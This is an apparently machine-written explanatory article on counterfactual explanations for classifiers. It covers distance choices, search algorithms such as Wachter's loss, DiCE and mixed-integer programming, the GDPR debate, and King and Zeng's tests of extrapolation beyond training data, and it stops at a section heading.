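# Counterfactual explanations for neural models and the limits set by training data coverage

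## What a counterfactual explanation says

A counterfactual explanation is a statement that a model would have given a specific different answer if its input had differed in a specific way. Suppose a model refuses a loan application and the bank writes to the applicant, "With 8,000 less debt, you would have been approved." The letter gives a change to one fact about the applicant and the answer that would have resulted, without disclosing anything about the inside of the model. Explanations for images and text take the same form, with changes to pixels or words.

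The bank's model is a classifier, a function that takes a description of a case and returns one answer from a fixed set, here "approve" or "refuse". The developers fitted its rule to training data, a collection of past cases with known results, such as the income, debt, age and job of earlier borrowers and whether each of them repaid. Those cases came from a distribution, meaning that some combinations of values are common among the people who apply to this bank, some are rare, and some never occur. If the classifier is a neural network, the fitted rule consists of numerical weights. Even a toy network with two layers of 20 units can have 941 of them, and a list of these weights would be of little use to most applicants.

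The application that the bank refused is the original input, x. The same application with 8,000 less debt is the alternative input, x', or the alternative for short. The target answer is "approve". Suppose we plot every possible application as a point, with debt on one axis and income on the other. The model approves applications in some regions and refuses the rest, and the decision boundary is the line where its answer switches. A counterfactual explanation reports a point on the other side of this line from x.

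### The search problem

There are usually many such points, so the usual request is for a near one:

minimise d(x, x') over all x', subject to f(x') = target

Here f is the model and d is a distance, which expresses the difference between two inputs as a single number. The model stays fixed and only the input changes. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) sets out the version that most later work starts from, which replaces the strict condition with a penalty for missing the target.

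*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example of a classifier with three features, each 0 or 1. The classifier outputs 1 if the first two features are both 1 or if the third is 1, so the original input (1, 0, 0) gets 0. The distance d is the number of features that differ from the original input. Of the three inputs at distance one, (0, 0, 0) still gets 0, while (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) both get 1. The problem therefore has two solutions, and nothing in the model makes either of them the real explanation.

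Someone also has to choose how to measure distance, including whether 8,000 of debt counts as a bigger change than two years of age. The model doesn't determine this, and weighting the two differently can produce a different explanation for the same applicant.

### What people want from an alternative

An alternative is valid if the explained model gives the target answer for it. It is minimal if no other valid alternative is closer to the original under the chosen distance. It is sparse if it changes few features, which keeps the explanation short enough to read. It is plausible if it looks like a case that the distribution behind the training data could produce. It is actionable if the person could bring it about. The real-life changes a person can make to obtain a better decision are called recourse.

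These properties can conflict. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grade average and their entrance exam score, with race coded as 0 for white and 1 for black. They then asked what would have to change for each student to get an average prediction. Under plain squared distance, the nearest answer for one white student moved the grade average from 3.1 to 3.0 and race from 0 to 0.3. That alternative is valid and very close, but no student could have a race value of 0.3. When the researchers forced race to be 0 or 1, the nearest answer for the same student cut the grade average to 1.5 and slightly lowered the exam score. By those rounded figures, the squared distance rises from about 0.1 to about 2.9. For another student, the same constraint produced a grade average of −1.6. Rescaling the features brought the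 grades back to normal values, so the distance measure was partly at fault, but fractional races still appeared and the researchers had to rule them out by hand.

The conflict is sharper with images. Changes too small for a person to notice can flip a classifier's answer. Wachter and colleagues suggest, informally, that this happens because the altered picture lies slightly outside the space of real images. They conclude that whether an alternative comes from a possible world matters at least as much as how close it is to the original input.

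Sparsity can also reduce plausibility. In *Explanation Hacking*, Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024) mention a medical system that advises a patient to gain weight and lower their body mass index. For an adult of fixed height, the index rises with weight, so a plausible counterfactual that changes one must change the other in proportion.

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh's main example shows a conflict between closeness and actionability. A model refuses a 65-year-old a loan. The nearest alternative that would be approved is the same applicant five to ten years younger. Another valid alternative, further away, has 50,000 less debt and 20,000 more income a year. Only the second is useful as advice. But age weighed most in the decision, and an applicant who hears only about debt won't learn that and may miss grounds for a complaint. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh conclude that explanations should aim at understanding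 before recourse. They also present the opposing view, that people need to plan their lives and that advice they can act on gives them some control over how institutions treat them. A bank could give both explanations, and Wachter and colleagues recommended offering several different alternatives for much the same reason.

Some conflicts are logical, so offering more alternatives cannot remove them. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) proved that certain sets of desirable properties cannot hold together. For example, no method can always return an explanation that consists only of new values and guarantees a different answer whatever the remaining features are. Suppose a classifier answers "yes" only when exactly one of two boxes is ticked, and a form has both blank. Ticking either box gives "yes" only while the other stays blank, and ticking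 both gives "no" again, so no set of new values guarantees the change. The sentence about the debt has the same weakness, because it depends on the rest of the application staying the same.

Feature-importance scores are the other common way to explain a single prediction. They estimate how much each feature contributed, often by fitting a simple model that approximates the complicated one near the original input. Amgoud and Cooper describe the contrast as "why" against "why not": the applicant's income of $20,000 is why she is not eligible, and an income of $35,000 would have made her eligible. She cannot learn from a high score for income how much more she would need, or whether any rise would be enough. She can learn this from a counterfactual explanation, but not whether the features it leaves unchanged also affected the prediction. In the law-school experiment, the same network scored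 every student. The alternatives for black students changed their race, but those for white students did not once the researchers had rescaled the features and fixed race at 0 or 1. An alternative that changes race is therefore evidence that the prediction depends on race, but the prediction may also depend on race when the alternative leaves it unchanged.

### From possible worlds to models

The idea of a nearest alternative comes from philosophy. In *Causation*, Lewis (1973) ordered possible worlds (complete ways things might have been) by their overall similarity to the actual world. Under his rule, "if A were true, C would be true" holds when some world with both A and C is closer to ours than any world with A but not C, or trivially when A is impossible. If there are closest worlds where A is true, the first condition means that C is true in all of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia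 of Philosophy, Robert Stalnaker and others developed similar accounts at about the same time.

In the loan example, the closest case with 8,000 less debt is the one in which everything else stays the same, so "With 8,000 less debt you would have been approved" is true if the model approves that case. The rule also explains why adding a condition can make a true counterfactual false. "With 8,000 less debt and no job you would have been approved" may well be false even when the shorter version is true, because the closest case that meets both conditions is a different one.

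The bank's search differs from Lewis's setting in two ways. Lewis asks what would follow from a given condition, whereas the bank looks for a condition that would produce the result it wants. The search can also stop at one alternative that works, while Lewis's rule concerns all the closest cases. Ignatiev and colleagues make this second difference precise. In their three-feature example, "if one feature had been different, the answer would have been 1" is false, because (0, 0, 0) is as close as the other alternatives and still gets 0, but "if the second or the third feature had been 1, the answer would have been 1" is true.

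Lewis declined to say exactly how to weigh one respect of similarity against another, and thought some vagueness should remain. A program has to compute similarity as a number, so whoever defines d must specify the weighting that Lewis left open.

Wachter and colleagues took their wording from the theory of knowledge. They treat the model as a believer and explain its belief p with a statement of the form "if q were false, S would not believe p". This statement describes only the believer. In their footnoted example, someone trusts a person for being a Capricorn. The counterfactual about that belief is true whatever one thinks of star signs.

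### Three claims in one sentence

Readers can interpret "with 8,000 less debt you would have been approved" in at least three ways, and each interpretation needs its own evidence.

The output claim is that the model returns "approve" when given the alternative. Running that version of the model once on the alternative is enough to check the claim, even if the alternative makes no sense. For example, the law-school network returned a grade for a student whose race was 0.3. The output claim covers only one input, so it does not imply that reducing the debt by 10,000 would also lead to approval. Showing that 8,000 is the smallest reduction that would lead to approval requires a search that rules out every nearer alternative.

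The learning claim is that the model's answer reflects something in its training data, for instance that past borrowers like this one, but with 8,000 less debt, mostly repaid. Checking this claim requires training cases close to the alternative, along with their recorded results; running the model again is not enough. Coverage is the extent to which the training data include cases like the one in question. An alternative is supported if there are such cases around it, preferably ones with the target answer. If the bank has lent to hundreds of people who resemble the alternative, the model's approval draws on their records. If it has lent to none, the model still returns an answer, but one extrapolated from people who differ from the alternative.

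The world claim is that if the applicant really paid off 8,000 of debt, the bank would approve her next application, or she would become a safer borrower. Supporting that claim requires knowledge of causes. Paying off the debt may empty a savings account that the model also looks at, and the bank may have replaced the model by the time she reapplies. Debt may also be correlated with default without causing it. Wachter and colleagues used no causal model and treated the features as independent. Yet one explanation in their diabetes example was that a woman would have had a risk score of 0.51 if her insulin level had been 154.3, which a patient could easily read as a treatment goal. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh similarly separate questions about a model's behaviour from questions about the world. They also report a proposal to call recourse advice a recommendation, because it needs causal information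 that an explanation of the model does not.

Any of the three can fail while another holds. Suppose the bank's few Capricorn borrowers all happened to repay, and the model is now more likely to approve Capricorns. "Born in another month, you would have been refused" is then true of the model's output and fits its data, even though people's birthdays have no effect on whether they repay.

### The argument from data protection law

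This form of explanation spread partly because of the law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people subject to certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In 2017 Wachter and colleagues interpreted that as a duty to give a general overview of the system. They argued that the regulation contained no binding right to an explanation of an individual decision, since the word "explanation" appears only in a non-binding recital. They proposed that institutions give counterfactual explanations anyway. These do not require an institution to disclose its algorithm or other people's data, and they could help people understand a decision, contest it, and get a different one in future.

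The aims need different evidence. If an applicant's file overstates her debt by 8,000, she can contest the refusal on the output claim alone, because the counterfactual describes her corrected file. An applicant who plans to spend two years paying off 8,000 is relying on the world claim.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union went further than the 2017 reading. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her too great a risk. The Court held that the GDPR gives people in her position "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the assessment worked and of its result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies that right, because neither is concise and intelligible enough.

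Paragraph 62 of the judgment then comes close to describing a counterfactual explanation. For profiling of this kind, the Austrian court "could" find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell the customer how far a variation in her personal data would have led to a different result. Such a statement is an output claim. A national court may accept it as enough, but the judgment does not oblige companies to provide one, and the paragraph sets no condition on how close or realistic the variation must be.

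The Court was stricter about which model the explanation must describe, requiring it to cover the procedure and principles "actually applied". A variation worked out on some other score would therefore not meet the duty, however clearly the company explained it. According to the Austrian court, the information Dun & Bradstreet gave the customer showed very good credit standing, while the actual profiling had marked her as not creditworthy.

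## Finding the smallest change that alters a prediction

A program that searches for an alternative needs a quantity it can lower step by step. The loss proposed by Wachter and colleagues adds two terms:

λ · (f(x') − target)² + d(x, x')

The first term is a penalty for missing the target, which here is a number such as a score or a probability. The second is the distance from the original input. The weight λ (lambda) determines how much a miss costs compared with distance. For d, Wachter and colleagues suggested adding up the changes in all the features, after dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD):

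d(x, x') = Σ |x_k − x'_k| / MAD_k

The MAD measures how much a feature varies. It is the median distance of the values in the dataset from the feature's median. If incomes vary widely, an extra 5,000 of income counts as a small change. Because the MAD uses medians, a few very rich borrowers hardly affect it.

### Descending the loss

Suppose a small network scores loan applications, and in one region of its inputs the score is

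score = 0.08 × income − 0.10 × debt − 2.0

with income and debt in thousands. The network approves scores above 0. An applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 20 gets −0.8, which corresponds to an approval probability of 0.31. Suppose also that the MAD is 10 for income and 4 for debt, and that the target is a score of 0.

Gradient descent starts from some x' and computes the gradient, the list of slopes showing how fast the loss changes with each feature. It then changes each feature slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats both steps until the loss stops falling. Developers train networks in the same way, except that training changes the weights instead of the input. The method requires a model with usable slopes and access to them. The bank's engineers have that access, but an outsider who sees only "approve" or "refuse" does not.

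The result depends heavily on λ. At the applicant's actual figures, another 1,000 of income reduces the penalty by about 0.13λ and adds 0.1 to the distance. If λ is below about 0.78, the loss is lowest at the original input and the search proposes no change. At λ = 1, the search raises income by 2,200 and the score is −0.63, which is still a refusal. At λ = 10, the increase is 9,200 and the score is −0.06. At λ = 100, the increase is 9,900 and the score is −0.006. Debt stays at 20,000 throughout because paying off 1,000 raises the score only slightly more than earning another 1,000 would, but adds 0.25 to the distance instead of 0.1.

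Wachter and colleagues therefore minimise the loss, raise λ, and minimise again until the prediction is close enough to the target. In *ACE*, Guerrero and Rojas (2025) identify this as the penalty method from optimisation theory, in which the solution should approach the strict problem's solution as λ grows without limit. In the loan example, the solution stays just short of the boundary at every finite λ, so the alternative is never quite valid. Setting the target slightly past the boundary solves this. With a target of 0.1 and λ = 10, the search ends at a score of 0.04, with income raised by 10.5.

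Within one linear region this loss has a single minimum, but across a whole network it can have many local minima, and gradient descent may stop at one that isn't the lowest. Wachter and colleagues ran the search from several random starting points, kept the best result, and suggested that the others could serve as additional explanations. Restarts improve the odds of finding the nearest alternative, but they don't guarantee that the best result is the nearest.

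### How the distance decides the explanation

The applicant can reach the boundary in several ways, and which one is nearest depends on how we measure distance:

| Change (thousands) | Sum of changes | Straight-line distance | Sum after dividing by MAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 more income | 10 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 8 less debt | 8 | 8 | 2.0 |
| 3.9 more income and 4.9 less debt | 8.8 | 6.2 | 1.6 |

The smallest value in each column is in a different row. If the bank adds up the changes in thousands, the letter about 8,000 less debt reports the nearest alternative. If it first divides each change by its MAD, the letter should say "With 10,000 more income, you would have been approved." Both statements are true of the same model and applicant, although, strictly, she needs slightly more than these amounts because approval requires a score above 0.

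In the general rule given by *DASH* (Pal, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), the smallest change in a linear region is the gap in the score divided by the size of the gradient, with size measured to match the chosen distance. If distance is the sum of the changes, the size is the steepest slope, so the smallest change is 0.8 / 0.10 = 8, all of it in debt. If distance is straight-line, the size is the length of the gradient, √(0.08² + 0.10²) = 0.128, so the smallest change is 6.2, spread over both features. If distance is the largest change to any one feature, the size is the sum of the slopes, 0.18, so income and debt each move by 4.4. The rule is exact only if the whole step stays inside the region where the formula for the score holds.

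The law-school network shows the same effect on real data. For the white student whose grades had to fall so sharply once race was fixed, the explanation with MAD scaling left grades unchanged and lowered the entrance exam score from 39 to 34. Depending on which explanation they saw, readers would think that either grades or the exam decided the prediction.

MAD scaling is a reasonable default, but it measures how much people differ from each other, not how hard it is for one person to change. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, point out that for a categorical feature such as education, getting another degree is hard however common each level is in the data. They count any change of category as a distance of 1 and let users weight the features themselves.

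### Searching with labels alone

*Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2017) introduced Growing Spheres, an algorithm that needs only the original input and the model's predicted classes, without gradients, probabilities or other data. The algorithm samples random points inside a small ball around the input. If any of them has a different predicted class, the algorithm halves the radius and samples again until none does, to avoid overlooking a nearer part of the decision boundary. It then samples in successively larger shells until it finds a point with a different predicted class. If it finds several in the same shell, it keeps the closest.

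This counterfactual point usually differs from the original in every feature, so the algorithm then simplifies it. It restores the feature that changed least to its original value and runs the model again. It repeats this with the next smallest change for as long as the prediction still differs from the original one.

In the loan example, with shells one unit wide, the first approvals appear between 6 and 7 units out, close to the straight-line solution of 3.9 more income and 4.9 less debt. The algorithm then resets income, the smaller change. Paying off 4.9 of debt alone raises the score only to about −0.3, so the model still rejects the application and the algorithm stops. It reports a change to both features, although a larger change to debt alone would have been enough.

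Laugel and colleagues tested the method on a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees and has no gradient to follow. It used 58 features to predict whether a news article would be shared more than 1,400 times. No explanation changed more than 17 features, and 80% changed nine or fewer. The model predicted that a piece headed "The White House is Looking for a Few Good Coders" would be unpopular, and two changes were enough to reverse the prediction. The least-shared article that the piece referred to would have needed 2,016 more shares, and a measure of the popularity of the piece's keywords would have had to rise by 913.

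The main drawback is that the program has to run the model many times. Laugel and colleagues drew 10,000 points per shell and started with a radius of 0.001, so reaching a distance of 0.1 would take about a million runs. The algorithm can also miss the nearest part of the boundary because it tests only a sample of points. In the two-feature loan example, about 15% of a circle of radius 7 lies on the approved side. With dozens of features, the share can be so small that the sample contains no approved points.

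Running the classifier a million times is impractical if another company owns it and charges for each query. Guerrero and Rojas therefore fit a statistical model to the outputs received so far. This model estimates the classifier's output at untried points and the uncertainty of each estimate, and the program next queries the point with the largest expected improvement.

### Several alternatives at once

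DiCE, by Mothilal and colleagues, searches for a set of k alternatives that differ from each other, so that a person has more than one option. It uses gradient descent, so it needs the same access to the model as Wachter's method. Its loss averages the penalty and the distance over the k alternatives and subtracts a reward for diversity.

The reward is the determinant of a matrix of similarities, where the similarity between alternatives i and j is 1 / (1 + the distance between them). For two alternatives with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s². If they are identical, s = 1 and the reward is 0. In the loan example, "10 more income" and "8 less debt" differ by 1.0 MAD in income and 2.0 MAD in debt. DiCE averages these differences over the features, so the distance is 1.5, the similarity is 0.4 and the reward is 1 − 0.4² = 0.84.

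DiCE also replaces the squared penalty with a hinge loss, which falls to zero once the prediction is past the boundary by a set margin. With a squared penalty and a target probability of 1, the search keeps changing the input after the prediction has flipped, so the changes are larger than necessary. In Mothilal and colleagues' formula, the penalty on the loan model would reach zero at a score of 1, a probability of 0.73. The search would therefore try to raise the applicant's score by 1.8, although 0.8 would bring her to the boundary. A final step undoes small changes to numerical features as long as the prediction stays flipped.

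Sanderson, Mao and Woo (2025), in *GradCFA*, measured the trade-off between closeness to the original and the probability of the target answer on a credit approval dataset. The alternatives from Wachter's method were about four times closer to the original than those from DiCE (0.03 against 0.12 on their scale), but the network gave the target answer an average probability of 0.56, compared with 0.64 for DiCE.

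A model predicted that an unmarried 22-year-old woman with a high-school education and a service job earned $50,000 or less. DiCE returned four alternatives. In one she is 34, self-employed and has a doctorate. In another she has a professional degree, works 57 hours a week and is married. Mothilal and colleagues suspect that marriage appears because married people in the data earn more.

In tests on four datasets, nearly all of DiCE's alternatives were valid, even when it generated ten at a time, but the method doesn't guarantee validity. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) reports average validity of 100% on two credit datasets under DiCE's default settings, but between 68% and 99% on hospital triage data. Running the model on each alternative before showing it to anyone catches the invalid ones but doesn't replace them.

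### Exact search in ReLU networks

Many networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input when it is positive (on) and 0 otherwise (off). Each pattern of on and off units defines a region of inputs where the network's score is a single linear formula, like the one in the loan example. The nearest alternative overall is the closest one in any region, and n units allow up to 2ⁿ patterns.

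Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations*, search these patterns with mixed-integer programming, a standard technique for minimising a quantity when some variables must be whole numbers. They describe each unit by its output ẑ, a switch δ that is 0 or 1, and a lower bound l and upper bound u on its input:

ẑ ≥ 0, ẑ ≥ z, ẑ ≤ u·δ, ẑ ≤ z − l·(1 − δ)

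With δ = 1, these constraints force ẑ to equal z, and with δ = 0 they force ẑ to be 0. Together they reproduce the network exactly. One more constraint requires the target answer, and a solver then minimises the distance. The solver can discard a whole group of patterns if even the closest point the group could contain is further away than one it has already found.

Tight bounds on z, the input to a unit, save much of the computation. If the lower bound is positive, the unit is always on, so the solver can skip the case where it is off. The bounds are tighter when the search covers a smaller region around the original input, so one version of the method starts by searching very close to it. The method doubles the search distance until it finds an alternative, then narrows down the distance to the nearest one.

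The solver needs every weight in the network. *CONFEX* (2025) points out that the solver is mathematically guaranteed to find the closest valid alternative if one exists, whereas gradient methods can miss valid alternatives or stop at a more distant one. On networks with two layers of 10 units, Mohammadi and colleagues found closer alternatives than DiCE did, and found them faster. DiCE also failed to find any for 2 of 500 people in an income dataset. As the networks grew, the solver lost its speed advantage, and despite the guarantee, rounding problems in the software sometimes made it miss an explanation or return one that was too far away.

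Some of this difficulty is unavoidable. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, review proofs that finding the nearest alternative for a ReLU network is NP-complete. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every such problem in time that grows only polynomially with its size. Under the same assumption, they prove that no polynomial-time algorithm for yes-or-no features can guarantee a Wachter loss within even an exponentially large factor of the minimum. These results concern worst cases, and Artelt and colleagues describe numerical features as largely unexplored.

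Typical cases can be much easier. Pal and colleagues combined single-feature changes with gradient steps in 9,000 searches on networks of up to 32 layers. In 94.6% of them, their program came within 5% of the shortest distance that any of the inexact methods found, and the median search took 0.06 seconds. The best competitor, which they adapted from work on adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a classifier), did so in 41.1%. An exact solver proved the shortest possible distance in 3,448 cases, the only ones where the program's answers could be checked against it. The program came within 1% of that distance in 82.7% of those cases.

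Ignatiev and colleagues ran several of these methods on the same 3,755 predictions by small ReLU networks, with two hidden layers of 16 and 8 units:

| Search | Predictions with a valid alternative | Features changed (median) | Time (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter's loss | 89.4% | 15 | 2.6 s |
| Growing Spheres | 98.3% | 9 | 11.3 s |
| DiCE | 100% | 2 | 0.2 s |
| Exact search by Ignatiev and colleagues | 100% | 1 | 0.08 s |

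The high figure for Wachter's loss is surprising because its sum of absolute changes is supposed to keep most features unchanged. A likely reason is that gradient descent from a random start seldom returns a feature to exactly its original value, and the comparison counts any difference as a change. The exact search in the last row solves a different problem from that of Mohammadi and colleagues. It finds a set of features from which none can be dropped, but it doesn't minimise how far their values move. It also identifies which unchanged features must keep their values for the new prediction to be certain, with a median of 17 such features.

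### Fixed features and allowed ranges

These searches can propose impossible changes, such as making a person younger, unless someone supplies rules against them. In gradient descent, the program can apply these rules after every step. Sanderson and colleagues reset fixed features to their original values, keep the others within an allowed range, and let users specify that a feature such as age may only increase. Pal and colleagues correct every candidate in this way before they run the model on it. The original Growing Spheres had no such rules, and Laugel and colleagues left them for future work. In mixed-integer programming, each rule is another constraint, such as "new age ≥ current age".

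Categorical features need more care. The usual encoding gives each category its own number, 1 for the category that applies and 0 for the rest. Mixed-integer programming can require these numbers to be whole and to add up to 1. DiCE lets them take fractional values during the search and picks the largest at the end. Rounding can change the prediction, so the program has to check the rounded version. Wachter and colleagues avoided fractions by running the search twice, with race set to 0 and then to 1, and keeping the result closer to the original input. This is easy for one feature, but ten yes-or-no features would need 1,024 runs.

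Rules about which changes are allowed can affect the explanation as much as the choice of distance measure does. Suppose the applicant can't raise her income above 45. With MAD scaling, the nearest alternative is now 5 more income and 4 less debt, at a distance of 1.5 instead of 1.0. If her debt is fixed as well, her score can't rise above −0.4 in this region, so the region contains no valid alternative. Gradient descent would stop there without showing whether another region has one. An exact solver covers all the regions and can prove that no alternative exists if that is the case.

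The allowed ranges often come from the training data. Wachter and colleagues capped values at the training range in their diabetes example, and Sanderson and colleagues use the observed minimum and maximum by default. The MADs also come from the data, but the ranges and MADs describe only one feature at a time, so the search could return an income of 50 with a debt of 20 even if the bank had never lent to anyone with that combination. Some methods add a check for this, including those of Sanderson and colleagues and of Guerrero and Rojas. The basic search tests its answer only against the model, without checking for similar training cases or whether those borrowers repaid.

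## Why predictions far from the training data are weak evidence

A fitted model returns an answer for every input of the right form, however strange. If a linear model adds $1,000 to someone's predicted income for one extra year of education, it adds $50,000 for 50 extra years. *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* (King and Zeng, 2006) uses this example to point out that the calculation is the same in both cases. The model's output doesn't indicate that the second prediction is unrealistic.

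### Three gaps in coverage

Suppose the bank has lent to only two groups of people. The lower earners have incomes from 25 to 40 and debts from 10 to 25, in thousands as before. The higher earners have incomes from 60 to 90 and debts from 30 to 60. Each group has borrowers throughout its ranges.

An alternative with an income of 120 is outside the observed range, because nobody in the data earned more than 90. A program can detect this by checking each feature against the smallest and largest values recorded for it.

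The data also have a gap inside their range, as the bank has never lent to anyone who earned between 40 and 60. The applicant from the previous section earns 40 and owes 20, and the model would approve her under either "10 more income" or "8 less debt", once she is just past the boundary. The extra income would take her to 50, which is in the gap, while the lower debt would take her to an income of 40 and a debt of 12, where the bank has plenty of borrowers.

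Training data can also lack a combination of values that are each ordinary on their own. In the loan data, some borrowers have an income of 80 and others have a debt of 12, but no borrower has both. *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?* (Yousefzadeh and Cao, 2022) gives a medical example. The patients in a training set are between 25 and 60 years old, but the Hispanic patients are all between 30 and 40. A 50-year-old Hispanic patient is then a new kind of case, even though the data include many people of that age and many Hispanic people. Such gaps become more common as the number of features grows. Twenty yes-or-no features allow more than a million combinations, so a dataset of 50,000 loans must be missing most of them.

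### How far two models can disagree

Two models can fit the same data about equally well but give different predictions for an input. The answer then depends on which model the researcher happened to choose, which King and Zeng call model dependence. They proved that it can be larger for inputs farther from the data, and so they argue for distrusting predictions there.

Call the models g₁ and g₂, and let X* be a point in the middle of the data, or of a large cluster of data near the alternative x. The proof assumes that both models give the same prediction at X* and that their slopes are limited. Moving a distance of 1 changes the output of g₁ by at most L₁ and the output of g₂ by at most L₂:

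|g₁(x) − g₁(X*)| ≤ L₁ · |x − X*|

|g₂(x) − g₂(X*)| ≤ L₂ · |x − X*|

To get from g₁(x) to g₂(x), we can go by way of the two predictions at X*. The direct difference can't be larger than the sum of the three steps:

|g₁(x) − g₂(x)| ≤ |g₁(x) − g₁(X*)| + |g₁(X*) − g₂(X*)| + |g₂(X*) − g₂(x)|

The middle step is zero because the models agree at X*. Putting the slope limits into the other two gives the bound:

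|g₁(x) − g₂(x)| ≤ (L₁ + L₂) · |x − X*|

Suppose both models give a borrower at X* a 0.5 probability of repaying, and neither prediction changes by more than 0.02 per unit of distance. At a distance of 5, one model could predict 0.6 and the other 0.4, a difference of 0.2. At a distance of 20, they could predict 0.9 and 0.1, a difference of 0.8. A bank using the first model would then approve the borrower and a bank using the second would refuse, even though both models fit the past data equally well.

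The bound allows the two models to disagree by up to 0.8 at a distance of 20, but they may still agree there. If they do, they may both be right or both be wrong, because the bound compares the models with each other and not with the truth.

Assuming limited slopes is mild for the regression formulas that King and Zeng had in mind, but more restrictive for classifiers. It excludes functions that jump, so the bound doesn't apply to the answer "approve" or "refuse" itself, or to the output of a decision tree. The bound does apply to a neural network's score or probability, but the slopes there can be very steep, since some images change class after an alteration too small to see. If both slopes can reach 0.5, the bound allows a disagreement of 1 at a distance of 1, which is the whole range of a probability, so for such a network it can't rule out any level of disagreement even close to the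 data.

In at least one well-documented case, models that fitted the data about equally well disagreed about cases far from it. Doyle and Sambanis concluded in 2000, from a study of 122 civil wars, that large United Nations peacekeeping operations helped to secure peace afterwards. King and Zeng took each war, changed the decision on whether to send such an operation, and found that on average only 1.3% of the cases were close to the altered one. They then added one term to the statistical model to let the effect of an operation depend on how long the war had lasted. King and Zeng (2007) report in *Detecting Model Dependence in Statistical Inference* that neither version clearly fitted the data better. Operations had their largest effect after short wars in the original version, but after wars of ten years in the modified one, where the effect after short wars was not statistically significant.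 Doyle and Sambanis replied that their own version fitted better and that the policy implications were not opposed. King and Zeng answered that Doyle and Sambanis had reported only the most favourable of fourteen measures of fit.

Researchers can compare models only where they have data, so choosing a model more carefully doesn't make its predictions far from the data reliable. A confidence interval usually widens with distance from the data, but its formula is valid only if the model is correct, which is uncertain in that region.

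A well-tested theory can support a prediction far from the data. The political scientist James Morrow illustrated this with a friend's speculation about how the world would look if light travelled at 30 miles per hour. No data come close to that case, but relativity gives an answer that deserves some trust. King and Zeng agreed, but added that few theories in their own field fix the formula of a model. Prior knowledge about the function can also support extrapolation. *Into the danger zone* (2026) derives how far one can extrapolate reliably if the true function meets a precise smoothness condition. *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (2024) assumes that the function behaves no more extremely outside the data than within them, and replaces the single prediction with an upper and a lower limit. These limits coincide where there are data and can differ elsewhere. Both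 results depend on an assumption about regions without data. A loan officer makes a similar assumption in supposing that an applicant with an income of 120 is no riskier than one with an income of 90 and the same debt.

### Testing an alternative against the data

King and Zeng proposed two tests that need only the alternative and the input features of the training cases, not a model or the recorded outcomes.

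The first test is whether the alternative lies inside the convex hull of the training data, the smallest region that contains every training case and the straight line between any two of its points. With one feature, the hull runs from the smallest value to the largest. With two, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the plotted cases. King and Zeng call a prediction inside the hull interpolation and one outside it extrapolation.

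Computing the whole hull is impractical with many features because the number of faces grows too quickly. King and Zeng instead tested directly whether a point is inside it. A point is inside if it is a weighted average of training cases, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. For example, an income of 50 with a debt of 20 is inside because it is halfway between a borrower with an income of 40 and a debt of 10 and another with an income of 60 and a debt of 30. Standard software can use linear programming to find such weights, or prove that none exist, in seconds.

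The 50-year-old Hispanic patient also can't be a weighted average of patients in the data. If the data record "Hispanic" as 1 and everyone else as 0, an average equals 1 only if it uses Hispanic patients alone. Their ages run from 30 to 40, so no weighted average of their ages can reach 50.

The second test uses a distance introduced by the statistician John Gower. For each feature, it divides the difference between two cases by the range of that feature in the data, and then it averages over the K features:

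G = (1/K) · Σ |x_k − x'_k| / range_k

A distance of 0.3 means that the two cases differ, on average, by 30% of each variable's range in the data. King and Zeng count the training cases within a threshold distance of the alternative, and suggest setting that threshold at roughly the average distance between pairs of cases in the data. Dividing this count by the total number of training cases gives the share of the data that bears on the question.

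In the loan example, the range is 65 for income and 50 for debt:

| Alternative (income, debt) | Gap | Inside the hull? | Gower distance to nearest borrower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120, 50 | Beyond the range | No | 0.23 |
| 80, 12 | New combination | No | 0.18 |
| 35, 32 | New combination | Yes | 0.07 |
| 50, 20 | Empty region | Yes | 0.08 |
| 40, 12 | None | Yes | 0 |

The hull test detects only one of the two new combinations and misses the empty region. The distance measure detects all three and also shows that some gaps are much wider than others.

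King and Zeng applied both tests to the effects of democracy, which political scientists had studied for half a century. Each row of their dataset described one country in one year by its form of government, trade openness, infant mortality, military share of the population, population density and legislative effectiveness. They changed the form of government in one row at a time and left the other variables as they were. A counterfactual explanation that changes only the applicant's debt also keeps every other variable fixed.

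The tests gave sensible results for individual countries. An autocratic Poland in 1990 and a democratic Hungary in 1989 were inside the hull, while an autocratic Canada and a democratic Saudi Arabia in 1996 were outside it. About a quarter of the data were within a Gower distance of 0.1 of the democratic Hungary, and almost none were that close to the democratic Saudi Arabia.

| Change | Country-years | Inside the hull | Average share of data within 0.1 |
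|---|---|---|---|
| Full democracy to autocracy | 1,775 | 53.1% | 5.5% |
| Autocracy to full democracy | 4,039 | 17.6% | 2.4% |
| Partial democracy to autocracy | 1,376 | 80.5% | 12.3% |
| Autocracy to partial democracy | 4,039 | 61.8% | 4.2% |

The first two rows cover 5,814 country-years, and only 28.4% of those counterfactuals fell inside the hull. The smaller step from autocracy to partial democracy stayed inside far more often than the step to full democracy. Most of the comparisons behind published findings about democracy therefore relied on the model's formula to extrapolate beyond the observed countries, whichever effect of democracy the researchers were studying. This doesn't show that any of those findings is false.

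### The dispute over the convex hull

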